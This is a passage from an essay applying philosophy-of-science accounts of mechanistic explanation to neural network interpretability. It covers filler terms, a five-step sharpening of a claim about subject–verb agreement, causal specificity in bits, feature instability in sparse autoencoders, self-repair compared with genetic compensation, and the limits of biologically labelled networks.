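*Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) distinguishes two kinds of incomplete description. A *mechanism schema* is an abstract description that scientists can fill in with known parts and activities. One example is James Watson's diagram of how cells use genetic information, DNA → RNA → protein. The second arrow omits a lot of chemistry, but a biologist can look it up. A *mechanism sketch* has gaps that nobody can fill yet.

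Two early diagrams of protein synthesis show the difference between a missing step and a wrong one. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram that showed where the energy comes from and where in the cell assembly happens, but not how the amino acids are put in order. A year later Watson supplied this step by adapting an idea of the physicist George Gamow. Watson proposed that RNA contains holes whose shapes depend on the surrounding bases, and that each amino acid drops into a hole that fits it. If so, the RNA in ribosomes, where most of a cell's RNA is found, should vary between species about as much as proteins do. Belozersky and Spirin reported in 1958 that it hardly varies, although DNA varies widely. Watson's schema was wrong, but it was specific enough for this result to count against it. The result could not count against Zamecnik's diagram, which did not mention RNA.

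A gap in an explanation does little harm as long as people remember it is there. Zamecnik later recalled that his group had known since 1944 that DNA must have some role. Craver (2006), in *When mechanistic models explain*, is more worried about gaps hidden by "filler terms" such as "activate", "inhibit", "encode", "produce", "process" and "represent". These terms are harmless when people acknowledge them as placeholders, or when anyone in the field could replace them with a known process, as biologists can with "coding" in DNA. But if a term stands for an unknown process and people forget this, they wrongly believe they understand the mechanism.

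Several of these words are common in interpretability. Here are three sentences someone might write about the Dallas question, with replacements that an experiment could refute.

| Sentence with a filler word | What it leaves open | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| An early MLP layer processes "Dallas". | What the layer adds to the residual stream | The layer adds a vector for Texas, and it adds the same vector for "Houston". |
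| The middle layers represent the state. | Whether later layers use the information | With a vector for California in its place, the model answers "Sacramento". |
| An attention head encodes the request for a capital. | What would be different without the head | Without the head, the model names Texas or some other Texan city. |

None of the replacements mentions a weight. They are nearly as abstract as the originals, but each commits its author to a result.

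Machamer and his co-authors also distinguish abstraction from scope, the range of cases a schema covers. Watson's DNA → RNA → protein holds for most protein synthesis in most species. In some RNA viruses the schema is RNA → protein, and in retroviruses it is RNA → DNA → RNA → protein. These two are as abstract as Watson's but cover far fewer cases. Similarly, a detailed account of the Dallas prompt may hold only for that prompt, and adding detail about Dallas will not show whether it also holds for Oakland.

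### The dispute over detail

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, argue that a mathematical model explains a phenomenon, rather than redescribing it, only if its elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism. This requirement is called 3M, for "model-to-mechanism mapping". *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) quotes the full wording, which has two parts. The variables in the model must correspond to components, activities, properties or organisational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies between the variables must correspond to causal relations between the components. In the Dallas example, something in the network must correspond to "state", and changing it must change whatever corresponds to "capital".

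The requirement is needed because a model can predict well without explaining anything. Craver points out that one can predict the sunrise from a rooster's daily rhythm. A more serious case is the set of equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for the electrical impulse in a squid's nerve fibre. One can derive many electrical features of many kinds of neurons from these equations, but Hodgkin and Huxley insisted that the equations did not explain the impulse. Craver defends the distinction between prediction and explanation on the practical ground that someone who knows the mechanism can also say under which conditions the usual pattern would break down.

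Critics took 3M as a demand for ever more detail. In *Dynamical Models and Explanation* (2015), Lauren Ross attributes to Kaplan and Craver the view that a model explains better as it includes more relevant detail, and she disputes that view. But Craver had already written in 2006 that an ideally complete description would be too unwieldy for prediction and would not enlighten anyone, so the disagreement is over which details a model can legitimately omit.

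Defenders of abstraction have offered several answers. In *Abstraction and the organization of mechanisms* (2013), Levy and Bechtel argue that scientists can sometimes explain a system's behaviour by its pattern of causal connections alone, using tools such as graph theory. For instance, many different substances slow their own production, and their levels tend to stay steady as a result. In *Mechanistic Abstraction* (2016), Worth Boone and Gualtiero Piccinini go further, arguing that even an ideally complete mechanistic explanation abstracts, because it must identify what makes the mechanism the kind of mechanism it is. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed a revised requirement, 3M++, which builds abstraction into the mapping between model and target. According to *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026), 3M++ does not require the model's internal structure to be identical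 to the target's. Cao and Yamins accept a deep convolutional network as a mechanistic model of the primate visual pathway, for example, although it contains no biological cells.

To decide how abstract an explanation should be, the philosopher James Woodward recommends choosing causes that are *proportional* to the effect. The description of the cause should include whatever makes a difference to the effect and omit whatever does not. For example, if the effect is the name of a state capital, the state is about the right level of detail. The city is too specific, because swapping Dallas for Houston doesn't change the capital, and the region is too broad, because Texas and Louisiana are both in the South but have different capitals.

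This advice assumes a list of alternatives. In an experiment with only two prompts, Dallas and Oakland, the city predicts the answer as well as the state does, so proportionality gives no reason to prefer either. The state is the better choice only when the experiment includes a second Texan city. Anyone defending a level of description should therefore specify the range of inputs first.

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, doubts that philosophers of mechanism have any standard that separates good explanations from bad ones. She asks how a neuron comes to release neurotransmitters after exposure to them, and supplements the textbook answer with three bad ones:

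- One account puts a harmless side effect, a slight vibration of the membrane, into the chain of causes.
- Another divides the neuron into four large chunks and says that each changes the state of the next.
- A third describes every atom.

It is widely agreed that explanations should cite causes, use the right parts and stay at the right level, but Franklin-Hall argues that these standards have yet to be spelled out. She applies Craver's tests for a genuine component to quarters of neurons and finds that they pass. Several kinds of instrument can detect their properties, experimenters can manipulate them to change something else, they exist in healthy cells, and the properties that matter are stable. They also pass his test of mutual manipulability, under which changing the part changes the behaviour of the whole and vice versa. A philosopher who just accepts the parts that scientists accept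 is only reporting what scientists do. Franklin-Hall also asks why an explanation should stop one level down, since if breaking a system into parts explains it, breaking up the parts should explain it better.

A language model can easily be divided into the equivalent of quarter-neurons. In a network of 32 layers, "Dallas" changes the output of layers 1 to 8, which changes the output of layers 9 to 16, and so on until the model produces "Austin". Every link in this account is causal, but the account is useless, partly because it predicts only that disturbing one block will change something in the next. The account in terms of states is more specific, since it predicts "Sacramento" after one particular replacement. Franklin-Hall could reply that a more exact description of each block would yield the same prediction. But that description would have to specify which conditions of the second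 block lead to "Sacramento" and which to "Austin", so it would reintroduce the state under another name. Specificity rules out the bad explanations that are easiest to construct, but it does not settle which parts are real or where to stop.

### Five steps from a slogan to a claim

Suppose that a language model reads "The keys to the cabinet" and continues with "are". The subject, "keys", is plural, but the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular, so the model can't have copied the number of the last word. One explanation is that the model tracks whether the subject is plural. As stated, no result could refute this explanation. If the model had written "is", a defender could say that it tracked the number but failed to use it. If a probe found no trace of the number, the defender could say that the network stores it in a form the probe cannot read.

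The following steps close off these replies. The model has 32 layers, and all figures are invented.

1. Fix the range of inputs. The claim now covers openings of the form "The [noun] [preposition] the [noun]", built from 200 common nouns, before a present-tense form of "be". It does not cover subjects such as "the key and the lock" or "the team". The two nouns can be singular or plural in four combinations, and the model has to prefer the correct verb in at least 95 per cent of the openings in each group. The separate groups matter because a model that followed the nearest noun would always be right when both nouns have the same number. If that were so in nine tenths of the test sentences, it would score 90 per cent overall. *Refuted if* the model scores below 95 per cent in any group, since it then lacks the behaviour that the explanation is supposed to explain.

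2. Fix the place and time. Within a single pass through a transformer, time means the order of the layers. Suppose the claim is that from layer 6 onwards a certain direction in the residual stream at "keys" carries the number, that attention heads in layers 12 to 18 copy it to the last word, and that later layers use the copy to choose the verb. The researcher has to find the direction on other sentences, so as not to pick whichever one happens to work. *Refuted if* changing the number at "keys" straight after layer 6 leaves the verb as it was, or if changing it there after layer 18 still affects the verb, because by then the copying should be over.

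3. Fix the values. The variable has two values, singular and plural, which are the same for all nouns and follow grammar, not the number of objects. A plural value from "dogs" should therefore work in a sentence about keys. "Scissors" should have the plural value even for a single pair, and "furniture" the singular value even for a roomful. *Refuted if* the value from "dogs" has no effect on a sentence about keys, which would suggest a separate code for each noun, or if "scissors" turns out to have the singular value.

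4. Fix the size of the effect. Counting only "is" and "are", let the probability of "are" be 0.97 after "The keys to the cabinet" and 0.04 after "The key to the cabinet". In log-odds these are 3.48 and −3.18, a gap of about 6.65. The claim is that switching the variable from plural to singular in the first sentence closes at least 80 per cent of the gap, which would bring "are" down to 0.14 or lower. *Refuted if* "are" falls only to 0.60. That closes 46 per cent of the gap, although it would have confirmed a claim that the variable has "an effect". A high threshold also helps to exclude mere damage. An intervention that scrambled the network until it had no preference between the verbs would put "are" at 0.50, and would close 52 per cent of the gap without setting anything to singular.

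5. Say what must stay unchanged. Switching the number should also turn "were" into "was" and "have" into "has", because these depend on it too. It should not alter the tense or the topic. The claim could allow the combined probability of "is" and "are", among all possible next words, to change by two percentage points at most. *Refuted if* it falls from 30 per cent to 10 per cent, because the direction then carries something besides number.

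The slogan is now a specific claim that, for openings of this form, the network holds the subject's grammatical number as a two-valued quantity, first at the subject and later at the last word, and that switching it closes at least 80 per cent of the gap between the verbs without changing tense or topic. The claim still omits how the early layers recognise a plural noun, which heads do the copying, and what any weight contributes. If it failed at step 4, its author could say instead that the variable is one route among several, which may well be true but is clearly a different claim.

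### Measuring causal specificity

In *Causation in Biology* (2010), Woodward also distinguishes two senses in which a cause, rather than an explanation, can be specific. In the first sense, a cause is specific if it has many settings that each produce a different effect, giving fine control. A radio's tuning dial is specific in this sense, but its on/off switch is not. In the second sense, a cause is specific if it has few other effects and, ideally, the effect has few other causes. An example is a drug that lowers blood pressure and does nothing else. An explanation can be highly specific even if the cause it describes is not. For example, "this switch turns the radio on and off and never changes the station" rules out a great deal, even though the switch doesn't give fine control.

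Paul Griffiths and colleagues, in *Measuring Causal Specificity* (2015), turned the first sense into a number. They measure how much information the settings of a cause C give about its effect E when an experimenter chooses the settings:

I(Ĉ; E) = H(E) − H(E | Ĉ)

The hat on C means that an intervention fixes its value. H(E) is the entropy of the effect, which is the uncertainty about it before one knows the value C is set to, and H(E | Ĉ) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. To calculate an entropy in bits, one multiplies the probability of each outcome by its base-2 logarithm, adds up the products and reverses the sign. The intervention matters because correlated variables carry information about each other even if neither affects the other. A barometer reading helps predict tomorrow's weather, but moving the needle by hand does not change the weather, so the measure is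 zero.

| Settings, all equally likely | H(E) | H(E given Ĉ) | Causal specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight settings, eight distinct outputs | 3 | 0 | 3 bits |
| Eight settings, two equally frequent outputs | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Eight settings, of which one gives output A and seven give output B | 0.54 | 0 | 0.54 bits |
| Two settings, each giving its own output 90 per cent of the time | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 bits |

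In the first row, each output has probability 1/8, so the entropy is 8 × 1/8 × 3 = 3 bits, and knowing the setting leaves no uncertainty about the output. In the second row, four settings lead to each output, so the experimenter still has eight settings but can only choose between two results.

The causal specificity of a two-valued variable such as grammatical number can't exceed 1 bit. If setting the variable to plural gives "are" a probability of 0.97, and setting it to singular gives "are" a probability of 0.14, as in step 4, its causal specificity for the verb is about 0.6 bits. A variable for the state that perfectly controlled which of fifty capitals the model outputs would reach log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. The lower figure doesn't count against the plural claim, because a choice between two verbs carries at most 1 bit.

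The number of bits also depends on how often the experimenter uses each setting. A perfect two-valued switch gives 1 bit if both settings are equally frequent, but only 0.47 bits if one is used in 90% of trials. Papers that report the measure should therefore also report how often each setting was used.

A high score doesn't show that the explanation is right. If setting the state to Texas always produced "Sacramento", setting it to California always produced "Austin", and the other states were shuffled in the same consistent way, the score would still be 5.6 bits, because each setting would determine its answer. But the claim that the network works out the state and names that state's capital would be false. The measure also doesn't capture specificity in Woodward's other sense. A direction that switched the verb perfectly but also changed the topic would still get the full 1 bit. One can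 check for this by computing the same quantity for outputs that the direction should not affect, such as the tense, where it should be close to zero.

### Weak and strong hypotheses in interpretability

Leavitt and Morcos argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) that researchers relied too much on intuition and attractive pictures. One example is the saliency map, a heat map over an image that is meant to show which parts a network used. Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that many methods produced nearly the same maps after all the network's weights were reset to random values. An edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, often produced similar pictures. People found the maps convincing because edges stand out to people too. Another example is a neuron that appeared to track the sentiment of a text, but removing it hardly affected the network's ability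 to detect sentiment.

Leavitt and Morcos show what they want instead by improving, in stages, a hypothesis about neurons that respond selectively to some feature of the input, such as curves in an image.

| Grade | Hypothesis, in short | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function. | "Foundation" is so vague that nobody can say what the alternative would be. |
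| Weak | If selectivity is important, selective neurons should exist. | One can check this, but some may exist by chance or without being important. |
| Average | If selectivity is necessary for the highest accuracy, ablating selective neurons should lower accuracy. | It names a causal role, an experiment and a result. |
| Strong | Ablating curve neurons should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to their selectivity. If the network relies more on directions spread over many neurons, removing such a direction should do more damage. | It predicts where and how much, and states what a rival would predict. |

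The original slogan about plural subjects would be very weak on this scale. After the five steps, it resembles the strong hypothesis, except that its author has not yet named a competing explanation of the internal process.

Leavitt and Morcos say that the strong version separates necessity from sufficiency, but both of its experiments remove activity, and elsewhere in the paper they note that ablating single neurons can't test sufficiency. Testing whether a curve direction is sufficient would require adding it to the activations for an image without curves and seeing whether the network responds as if there were some. A further check, based on their own research, is to train the network differently. When they penalised a related property during training, the selectivity of neurons for particular classes of image, networks largely did without it and sometimes performed better.

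Six years later, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, judge that causal and mechanistic research comes closer to this standard, with hypotheses that range from weakly to moderately falsifiable. They want to use interpretability to debug models, and see three obstacles in the features that researchers currently find:

- Many features are non-specific, which means that intervening on one changes several behaviours. Such a feature would fail step 5, and lacks causal specificity in Woodward's second sense.
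- Many are inconsistent, because the same intervention shifts the behaviour on one input and not on a similar one. This is a failure at steps 1 and 4 together: the effect does not have the stated size over the stated range.
- They are underdetermined when several distinct features seem to influence the same behaviour and nothing shows which is the true cause.

One example is a feature for refusing requests. Researchers found it by training a sparse autoencoder on activations from chat-format text, and it did not carry over to ordinary web text. This refutes the claim that the feature controls refusal everywhere, but not the claim that it does so in chats, which may be all that a developer needs. The problem arises when people don't specify which claim they mean.

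Lee and colleagues also describe an imaginary translation model in whose training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. One neuron makes the model choose the masculine article in Spanish. The neuron could represent "doctor", in which case the model is biased, or "male", in which case it isn't. Sentences like those in the training data can't distinguish the two explanations, just as sentences whose two nouns have the same number can't show whether a model makes the verb agree with the subject or the nearest noun.

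The position paper relies on other people's experiments, so it does not establish how common the failures are. It also reports successes, such as a set of sparse autoencoders for code that improved a model's performance on tasks with regular expressions (patterns for searching text). Several features that influence one behaviour may each contribute part of the effect, so accounts based on different features conflict only if someone presents each feature as the whole cause.

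### Exploration before hypotheses

One might object that it is too early to demand this much specificity. Researchers need a fairly good idea of what is inside a network before they can specify the place, values and size of an effect, and nobody gets that idea by testing sharp hypotheses. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn defend exploratory work in interpretability along these lines in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024). They add that a qualitative observation can itself be strong evidence if it shows structure that is very unlikely to have come from anything but the object under study.

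Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, also recommend a gradual approach, which they take from the life sciences. Researchers look for patterns, guess at the parts and their functions, intervene, and refine their guesses over many rounds. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP classified an apple as a phone if someone stuck a label saying "phone" on it. Kästner and Crook say that researchers could not have foreseen this from ordinary reliability tests. Researchers exploring the model's internals found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

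Leavitt and Morcos call intuition an indispensable first step and object only to leaving it unverified. Their saliency maps also show how hard it is to apply Olah and Jermyn's criterion by eye. The maps had plenty of structure that seemed to come from the network, but much of it came from the edges in the image, and only a control experiment with random weights revealed this. Qualitative evidence of this kind is therefore strongest when someone has checked what the same method shows where there is nothing to find.

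Exploration does come first, as the objection says, but the final claim should still be specific. A researcher can explore freely on one set of sentences, write down the five specifications, and then test them on sentences not used in the exploration. If a specification fails, that failure is more useful than a failure of the slogan. Machamer and colleagues describe how biologists respond to a failed prediction by finding the stage where the schema breaks down and revising it. Similarly, if the plural claim fails only the step about values, because "scissors" has the singular value, the researcher can keep the place and the route and reconsider what the variable stands for.

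## How neural networks differ from molecular systems

Biologists developed their standards for mechanistic explanation by studying cells and brains. Neural networks are easier to examine than either, but they lack much of what makes an untested claim about molecules specific. These differences affect what an explanation has to state and which experiments can refute it.

### Access to the system

The owner of a network can read and set every number in it and repeat any run exactly, which no biochemist can do with a cell. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah points out that neuroscientists lack this access too, and that even a complete wiring diagram of a brain would not show how strong the connections are. Researchers can also rebuild parts of a network, as Cammarata and colleagues did when they rewrote a large piece of one from scratch and spliced it into a model.

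This access allows an explanation to be very specific. Its author can name the layer, the token position, the direction and the size of the effect, and anyone with the weights can check all four. Because repeating a run gives the same result, defenders of the explanation can't dismiss a failed prediction as measurement noise.

Researchers who test many components can easily find one that passes by luck. A model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads has 1,024 heads. If a head that plays no part in a behaviour has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test, about 51 irrelevant heads will pass. Reporting only the best of them shows very little, so the candidates need another test on new prompts.

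### What counts as a part

ATP is the same molecule in spinach and in mice, so two laboratories that disagree about what it does can still purify it and agree on what they are discussing. Researchers can be less sure that they are discussing the same feature of a neural network, because they obtain features by choosing how to divide up the network's activations.

One reason is *superposition*, in which a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. For example, two neurons can represent three features with directions 120 degrees apart: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). Projecting the activation onto a feature's direction gives a reading of that feature's strength. If only A is active, the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, so a component that ignores negative readings gets the right answer. If A and B are both active,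 the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and the readings for A and B are only 0.5 each. The arrangement therefore works best if the features are rarely active together.

Ablating a single neuron cannot remove one of these features without affecting the others. Setting the first neuron to zero deletes A, but it also lowers the reading of B or C from 1 to 0.75. Setting the second neuron to zero leaves A intact but makes B and C indistinguishable, since both now give the activation (−0.5, 0). Someone who tried only the first ablation and looked only at A might call the first neuron "the A neuron" and miss its contribution to B and C.

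Sparse autoencoders are meant to solve this problem by learning a "dictionary" of feature directions. But the dictionary depends on the seed, a number that sets the random values at the start of training. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, an early language model. The autoencoders each had 16,384 features and differed only in their seeds. The researchers counted two features as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about three quarters of the other dictionaries, but many features reappeared in nearly every dictionary and a smaller number in almost none.

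The unstable features mostly responded to superficial things such as punctuation or fragments of words. Because they were active less often, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as stable features, and the model's predictions still suffered much less. Yet the unstable features from different dictionaries occupied much the same region of activation space. This can happen if, for example, one dictionary describes a three-dimensional region by its three axes, while another includes the diagonal midway between them. The cosine between the diagonal and each axis is 1/√3, or 0.58, so the diagonal has no match in the first dictionary, although it lies within the region that the axes span.

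Anyone who makes a claim about "the Texas feature" should therefore check that it still holds with a new dictionary. If it does not, a claim about the region may still hold. Even a stable feature with a sensible label proves little by itself, since sparse autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights also yield features for which automatic methods produce plausible explanations. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of parts as a separate hypothesis. They point out that neuroscientists have the same difficulty. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers can still decode what an animal's task requires after excluding every neuron that is individually selective for it.

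### Laws that rule out mechanisms in advance

Mitchell's account of ATP synthesis was specific partly because thermodynamics determined the gradient it needed, which was about 210 millivolts with two protons per ATP. A reliable measurement of 50 millivolts would have been a serious problem for that version of the account, even if Mitchell had never mentioned energy.

Networks have constraints too. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) lists the number of parameters, the non-linearities, the overall size of the weights and the algorithms the architecture can represent. These are usually too loose to distinguish between the explanations people propose. For example, a large model can represent both a memorised link from Dallas to Austin and a two-step route through Texas.

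A neural network's architecture rules out some explanations of its behaviour. For example, a model with eight layers cannot carry out ten consecutive steps in a single pass if each step needs information from another token, because each layer moves information between tokens only once. In the prompt "Dallas is in a state whose capital is", nothing the model computes at "Dallas" can depend on the request for a capital, because attention heads cannot use information from later tokens. Checking an explanation against such limits takes little effort and should come before any experiment.

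Brains have a further constraint that standard transformers lack. The forum post *the case for radical optimism about interpretability* points out that spreading a computation widely takes a brain more energy, which favours keeping related processes close together. A standard transformer performs the same number of multiplications however widely it spreads a computation, so researchers can't assume that a process occupies a few neighbouring layers. They have to state where it happens and test that claim by experiment.

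### Direction of influence

In chloroplasts, blocking ATP synthesis slows the electron transport that drives it. But within one forward pass of a transformer, later computations cannot affect earlier ones, so anything upstream of an intervention can serve as a control. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) used upstream components as controls when measuring how parts of a model respond to a disturbance.

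Generating text introduces feedback because the model's output becomes part of its next input. The last layer in one pass can affect the first layer in the next, but only through the chosen token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, one token carries at most log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits, whereas a cell can have many feedback routes that nobody has mapped. After disturbing a late layer, an experimenter can close this channel by forcing the model to continue with the token it would have written without the disturbance. Later layers may still carry some of the disturbance forward to the next token, but earlier layers cannot. If a mistake perpetuates itself because the model rereads it, forcing the correct token should stop most of the damage.

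### One model or many

Every chloroplast in an acid bath is a new sample, and another laboratory can obtain more from another plant, whereas a thousand runs of one language model are all tests of the same network. Olah considers it an advantage that everyone can examine the same network, since neuroscientists soon lose access to the neurons they have recorded. This helps researchers check a finding, but it doesn't show that the finding holds for any other network. The 96 dictionaries of Gerasimov and colleagues likewise replicated the measuring tool but not the model.

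Training a large model many times is expensive, so researchers often have only a few seeds, which establish little about how common a mechanism is. Suppose a mechanism appears in all three independently trained models. If it occurred in only 37 per cent of all such models, the chance of this result would still be 5 per cent (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). To exclude shares below 95 per cent with the same confidence, researchers would need to find the mechanism in 59 models out of 59.

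A developer who wants to know how one deployed model handles a request only needs to study that model, but a general claim such as "language models work out the state first" needs evidence from more than one. A general claim is more likely to hold across models if it describes an algorithm without specifying which heads carry it out. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the algorithm stayed fairly constant across training, tasks and model sizes, although the components that carried it out changed.

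A high similarity score between two networks is no substitute for repeating the intervention. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, an extra training objective changed how neurons were organised in networks that recognise handwritten digits. Three standard similarity measures did not detect the change, although networks trained with and without the objective differed in how well they handled unfamiliar inputs.

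### States that the network never produces

Experimenters can set any activation to any value, so they can create combinations that would never occur in normal use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this happens. Suppose all natural activations for some class of input lie within a circle of radius r, with one at (r, 0) and another at (0, r), measured from the centre. Copying the first coordinate of the first point into the second gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre, about 41 per cent farther than any natural activation. Grant and colleagues prove that the same problem arises for nearly all shapes the natural activations could form, and they found departures from the natural range with three popular methods of intervention. They also note that some experiments multiply the strength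 of a feature by as much as fifteen.

Such a departure is harmless if later layers ignore it. It can mislead if it activates a pathway that is inactive in normal use, especially if that pathway produces the predicted answer. The experiment then appears to confirm an explanation of behaviour that the network never shows without intervention. Grant and colleagues reduced the departures with a training penalty that keeps altered activations close to natural ones, and they present this as a first step towards a solution.

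The acid bath was also unnatural, but a pH difference supplies energy according to the same law inside and outside the normal range. Researchers have no comparable law for predicting how a network will respond to activations unlike any it produced during training. A claim about how a network normally works therefore needs evidence from interventions that keep activations near their natural range. Researchers don't need such evidence to claim only that a direction can be used to steer the model.

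### Compensation in cells and networks

Despite these differences, removing a part from either a cell or a neural network often does less damage than the part's normal contribution would suggest, which misleads experimenters. In mice, disabling both copies of a gene had no prominent effect for two thirds of the genes tested, according to *Compensatory gene expression potentially rescues impaired brain development in Kit mutant mice*.

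Part of the reason is *compensation*, in which changes elsewhere hide the effect of a removal. The review *Genetic compensation* gives the example of mice without *Rpl22*, a gene for a ribosomal protein. The RPL22 protein normally inhibits a related gene, *Rpl22l1*. Without RPL22, *Rpl22l1* becomes more active and substitutes for the missing gene, so the mice still make proteins normally.

In other cases, the cell responds to the decay of the faulty messenger RNA, not to the missing protein. *Genetic compensation prevents myopathy and heart failure* reports that zebrafish with a mutation in the gene *actc1b* have only very mild muscle defects because a related gene takes over. If researchers instead leave *actc1b* intact and block its messenger RNA, the related gene does not take over and the fish develop severe muscle disease. Comparing the two ways of removing a protein can reveal what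 triggers the compensation. Compensation can also fail. Zebrafish that lack *vegfaa* increase the activity of a related gene but still have underdeveloped blood vessels, one of several such cases in *Exon-dependent transcriptional adaptation by exon-junction complex proteins Y14/RNP-4 and MAGOH/MAG-1*.

In neural networks, researchers call this *self-repair*. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual attention heads in models of several families and sizes, and found that later components partly made up for the loss. The repair was imperfect and varied greatly between prompts, sometimes overshooting the original effect. They traced some of it to the rescaling step before the output and some to small groups of neurons that normally counteract the head's output.

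Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, give an exact account of where the repair comes from. Their models had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Retrieval heads raise the score of the correct name, and copy-suppression heads lower it again. The measured quantity is the difference between the scores of the two names, in units called logits. After damage to retrieval heads,

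harm = deficit − release − backup − rescaling

The deficit is the direct contribution lost from the damaged heads, and the harm is the fall in the final score difference. Release is the reduction in how much the suppressing heads subtract, and backup is the net change in the contributions of all other components. The last term comes from the rescaling step. When Gupta and colleagues ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL, the repair was 0.97 logits, with 0.32 from release, 0.51 from backup and 0.14 from rescaling.

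The amount of repair depended strongly on model size. Gupta and colleagues compared six models from the Pythia family, all trained on the same data. For a deficit of 0.5 logits, the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, repaired 0.55 and ended up slightly better than before. The largest, with 12 billion, repaired only about 0.12. If ablating a head in a small model has little effect, the head may therefore still be important, because the model may have repaired the damage. The trend also appeared in a second family of models, but the study covers only this one task.

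Ahmad and colleagues question whether "repair" is the right word at all. They asked four models to judge statements as true or false, located one or two neurons that carried about half of the total effect on the verdict, and varied their signal gradually. Let λ be 1 when the signal is normal, 0 when it is midway between true and false, and −1 when it is the signal of the opposite statement. The contribution of a later neuron or direction r to the correct verdict then approximately followed a straight line:

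contribution = own + γ × λ

For example, a hypothetical neuron with an own contribution of 0.2 and a slope γ of −0.5 contributes −0.3 in the intact model, so it works against the verdict. When a researcher sets λ to 0, it contributes +0.2. The neuron was opposing the signal all along and now has less to oppose, although it looks as if a backup has switched on. Ahmad and colleagues call such a part a counterweight. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the results at two further values to within a median of 9 per cent of each part's range, whereas a true switch would have stayed at its resting level and then jumped. Of 81 directions tested, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of these were counterweights.

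This would also explain some of the variation that Rushing and Nanda saw, because setting a neuron to zero puts λ at a different value on each prompt. But the straight line holds only within the natural range, and Ahmad and colleagues chose the directions because their outputs were recognisable words for truth or falsity. Their result also does not settle what the backup in GPT-2 XL consists of, because Gupta and colleagues measured it as a net sum, which could include counterweights as well as parts that add new support.

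Counterweights resemble the *Rpl22* case, in which removing a part also removes some inhibition. The zebrafish case has no counterpart in a network with fixed weights, because no process detects the damage and responds to it. The later layers still compute the same functions, but from altered inputs, and only further training can change those functions. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair for one attention head grew steadily as the model trained further on the same task, until an abrupt shift.

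Ablation can also exaggerate a part's importance. Hu and colleagues cite experiments on zebra finches in which briefly silencing a brain region disrupted song immediately because it disturbed downstream circuits, although birds with permanent damage to the region recovered. In either kind of system, behaviour after ablation reflects both the loss of the part's contribution and the response of the rest of the system. An explanation is more specific if it predicts these two effects separately.

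Parts also serve several functions in both neural networks and molecular systems. The protein RPL22 helps to build ribosomes and limits production of the protein that can replace it. One attention head in GPT-2 Small suppresses whatever token the model is about to predict, so it takes part in many tasks. Describing it as "the head that lowers the score of Mary" would be correct for one kind of sentence but misleading about its overall function. This description would also wrongly imply that removing the head would leave other behaviour unchanged.

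### Networks with biological labels

The parts of a network are hard to identify, but one might try to assign their meanings before training. Biologists have done this with *biologically informed neural networks*, whose internal nodes are named after genes or pathways and connect only where biologists know of a relationship. *Biology‐informed neural networks learn nonlinear representations from omics data* describes an early example, DCell, which predicted the growth of yeast cells from their genes. Builders of such networks have often taken the names literally. For example, *Using interpretable deep learning to model cancer dependencies* states that the hidden layers of its network can represent actual signalling pathways.

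The 2026 preprint *The illusion of interpretability in biologically informed neural networks* tests this assumption where the right answer is known. A "teacher" network with given pathway weights produces noise-free data, and a "student" network with the same form and wiring learns from the teacher's inputs and outputs. The student can match the teacher's outputs perfectly without recovering either the weights between genes and pathways or the pathway activations. This happened with several kinds of task, wiring and depth.

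For example, suppose a gene with activity g belongs to pathways A and B, A passes on a × g, B passes on b × g, and the output is their sum. The data determine only a + b. If a + b = 1, a network in which A carries 90 per cent of the effect fits as well as one in which A carries 10 per cent. The node is labelled pathway A in both networks, but a biologist ranking the pathways by importance would put A above B in the first and below B in the second.

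Developers had noticed signs of the problem earlier. *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data* reported that results were hard to reproduce where the wiring was redundant, and proposed a modified training method. The preprint also calls for constraining the weights or activations during training. More recently, *Biologically informed neural network models are robust to spurious interactions via self-pruning* (Nordenstorm, Baghdassarian and colleagues, 2026) reported that such networks can cope with false connections, but the student network in the preprint failed even though it had none.

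The preprint shows that correct outputs and a plausible wiring diagram don't guarantee that a node represents what its label describes. The same caution applies when a researcher labels a feature "Texas" after training. Researchers may still be able to find out how the student computes its answers, since its weights and activations can be inspected like those of any network.

### Biology, physics and complex systems

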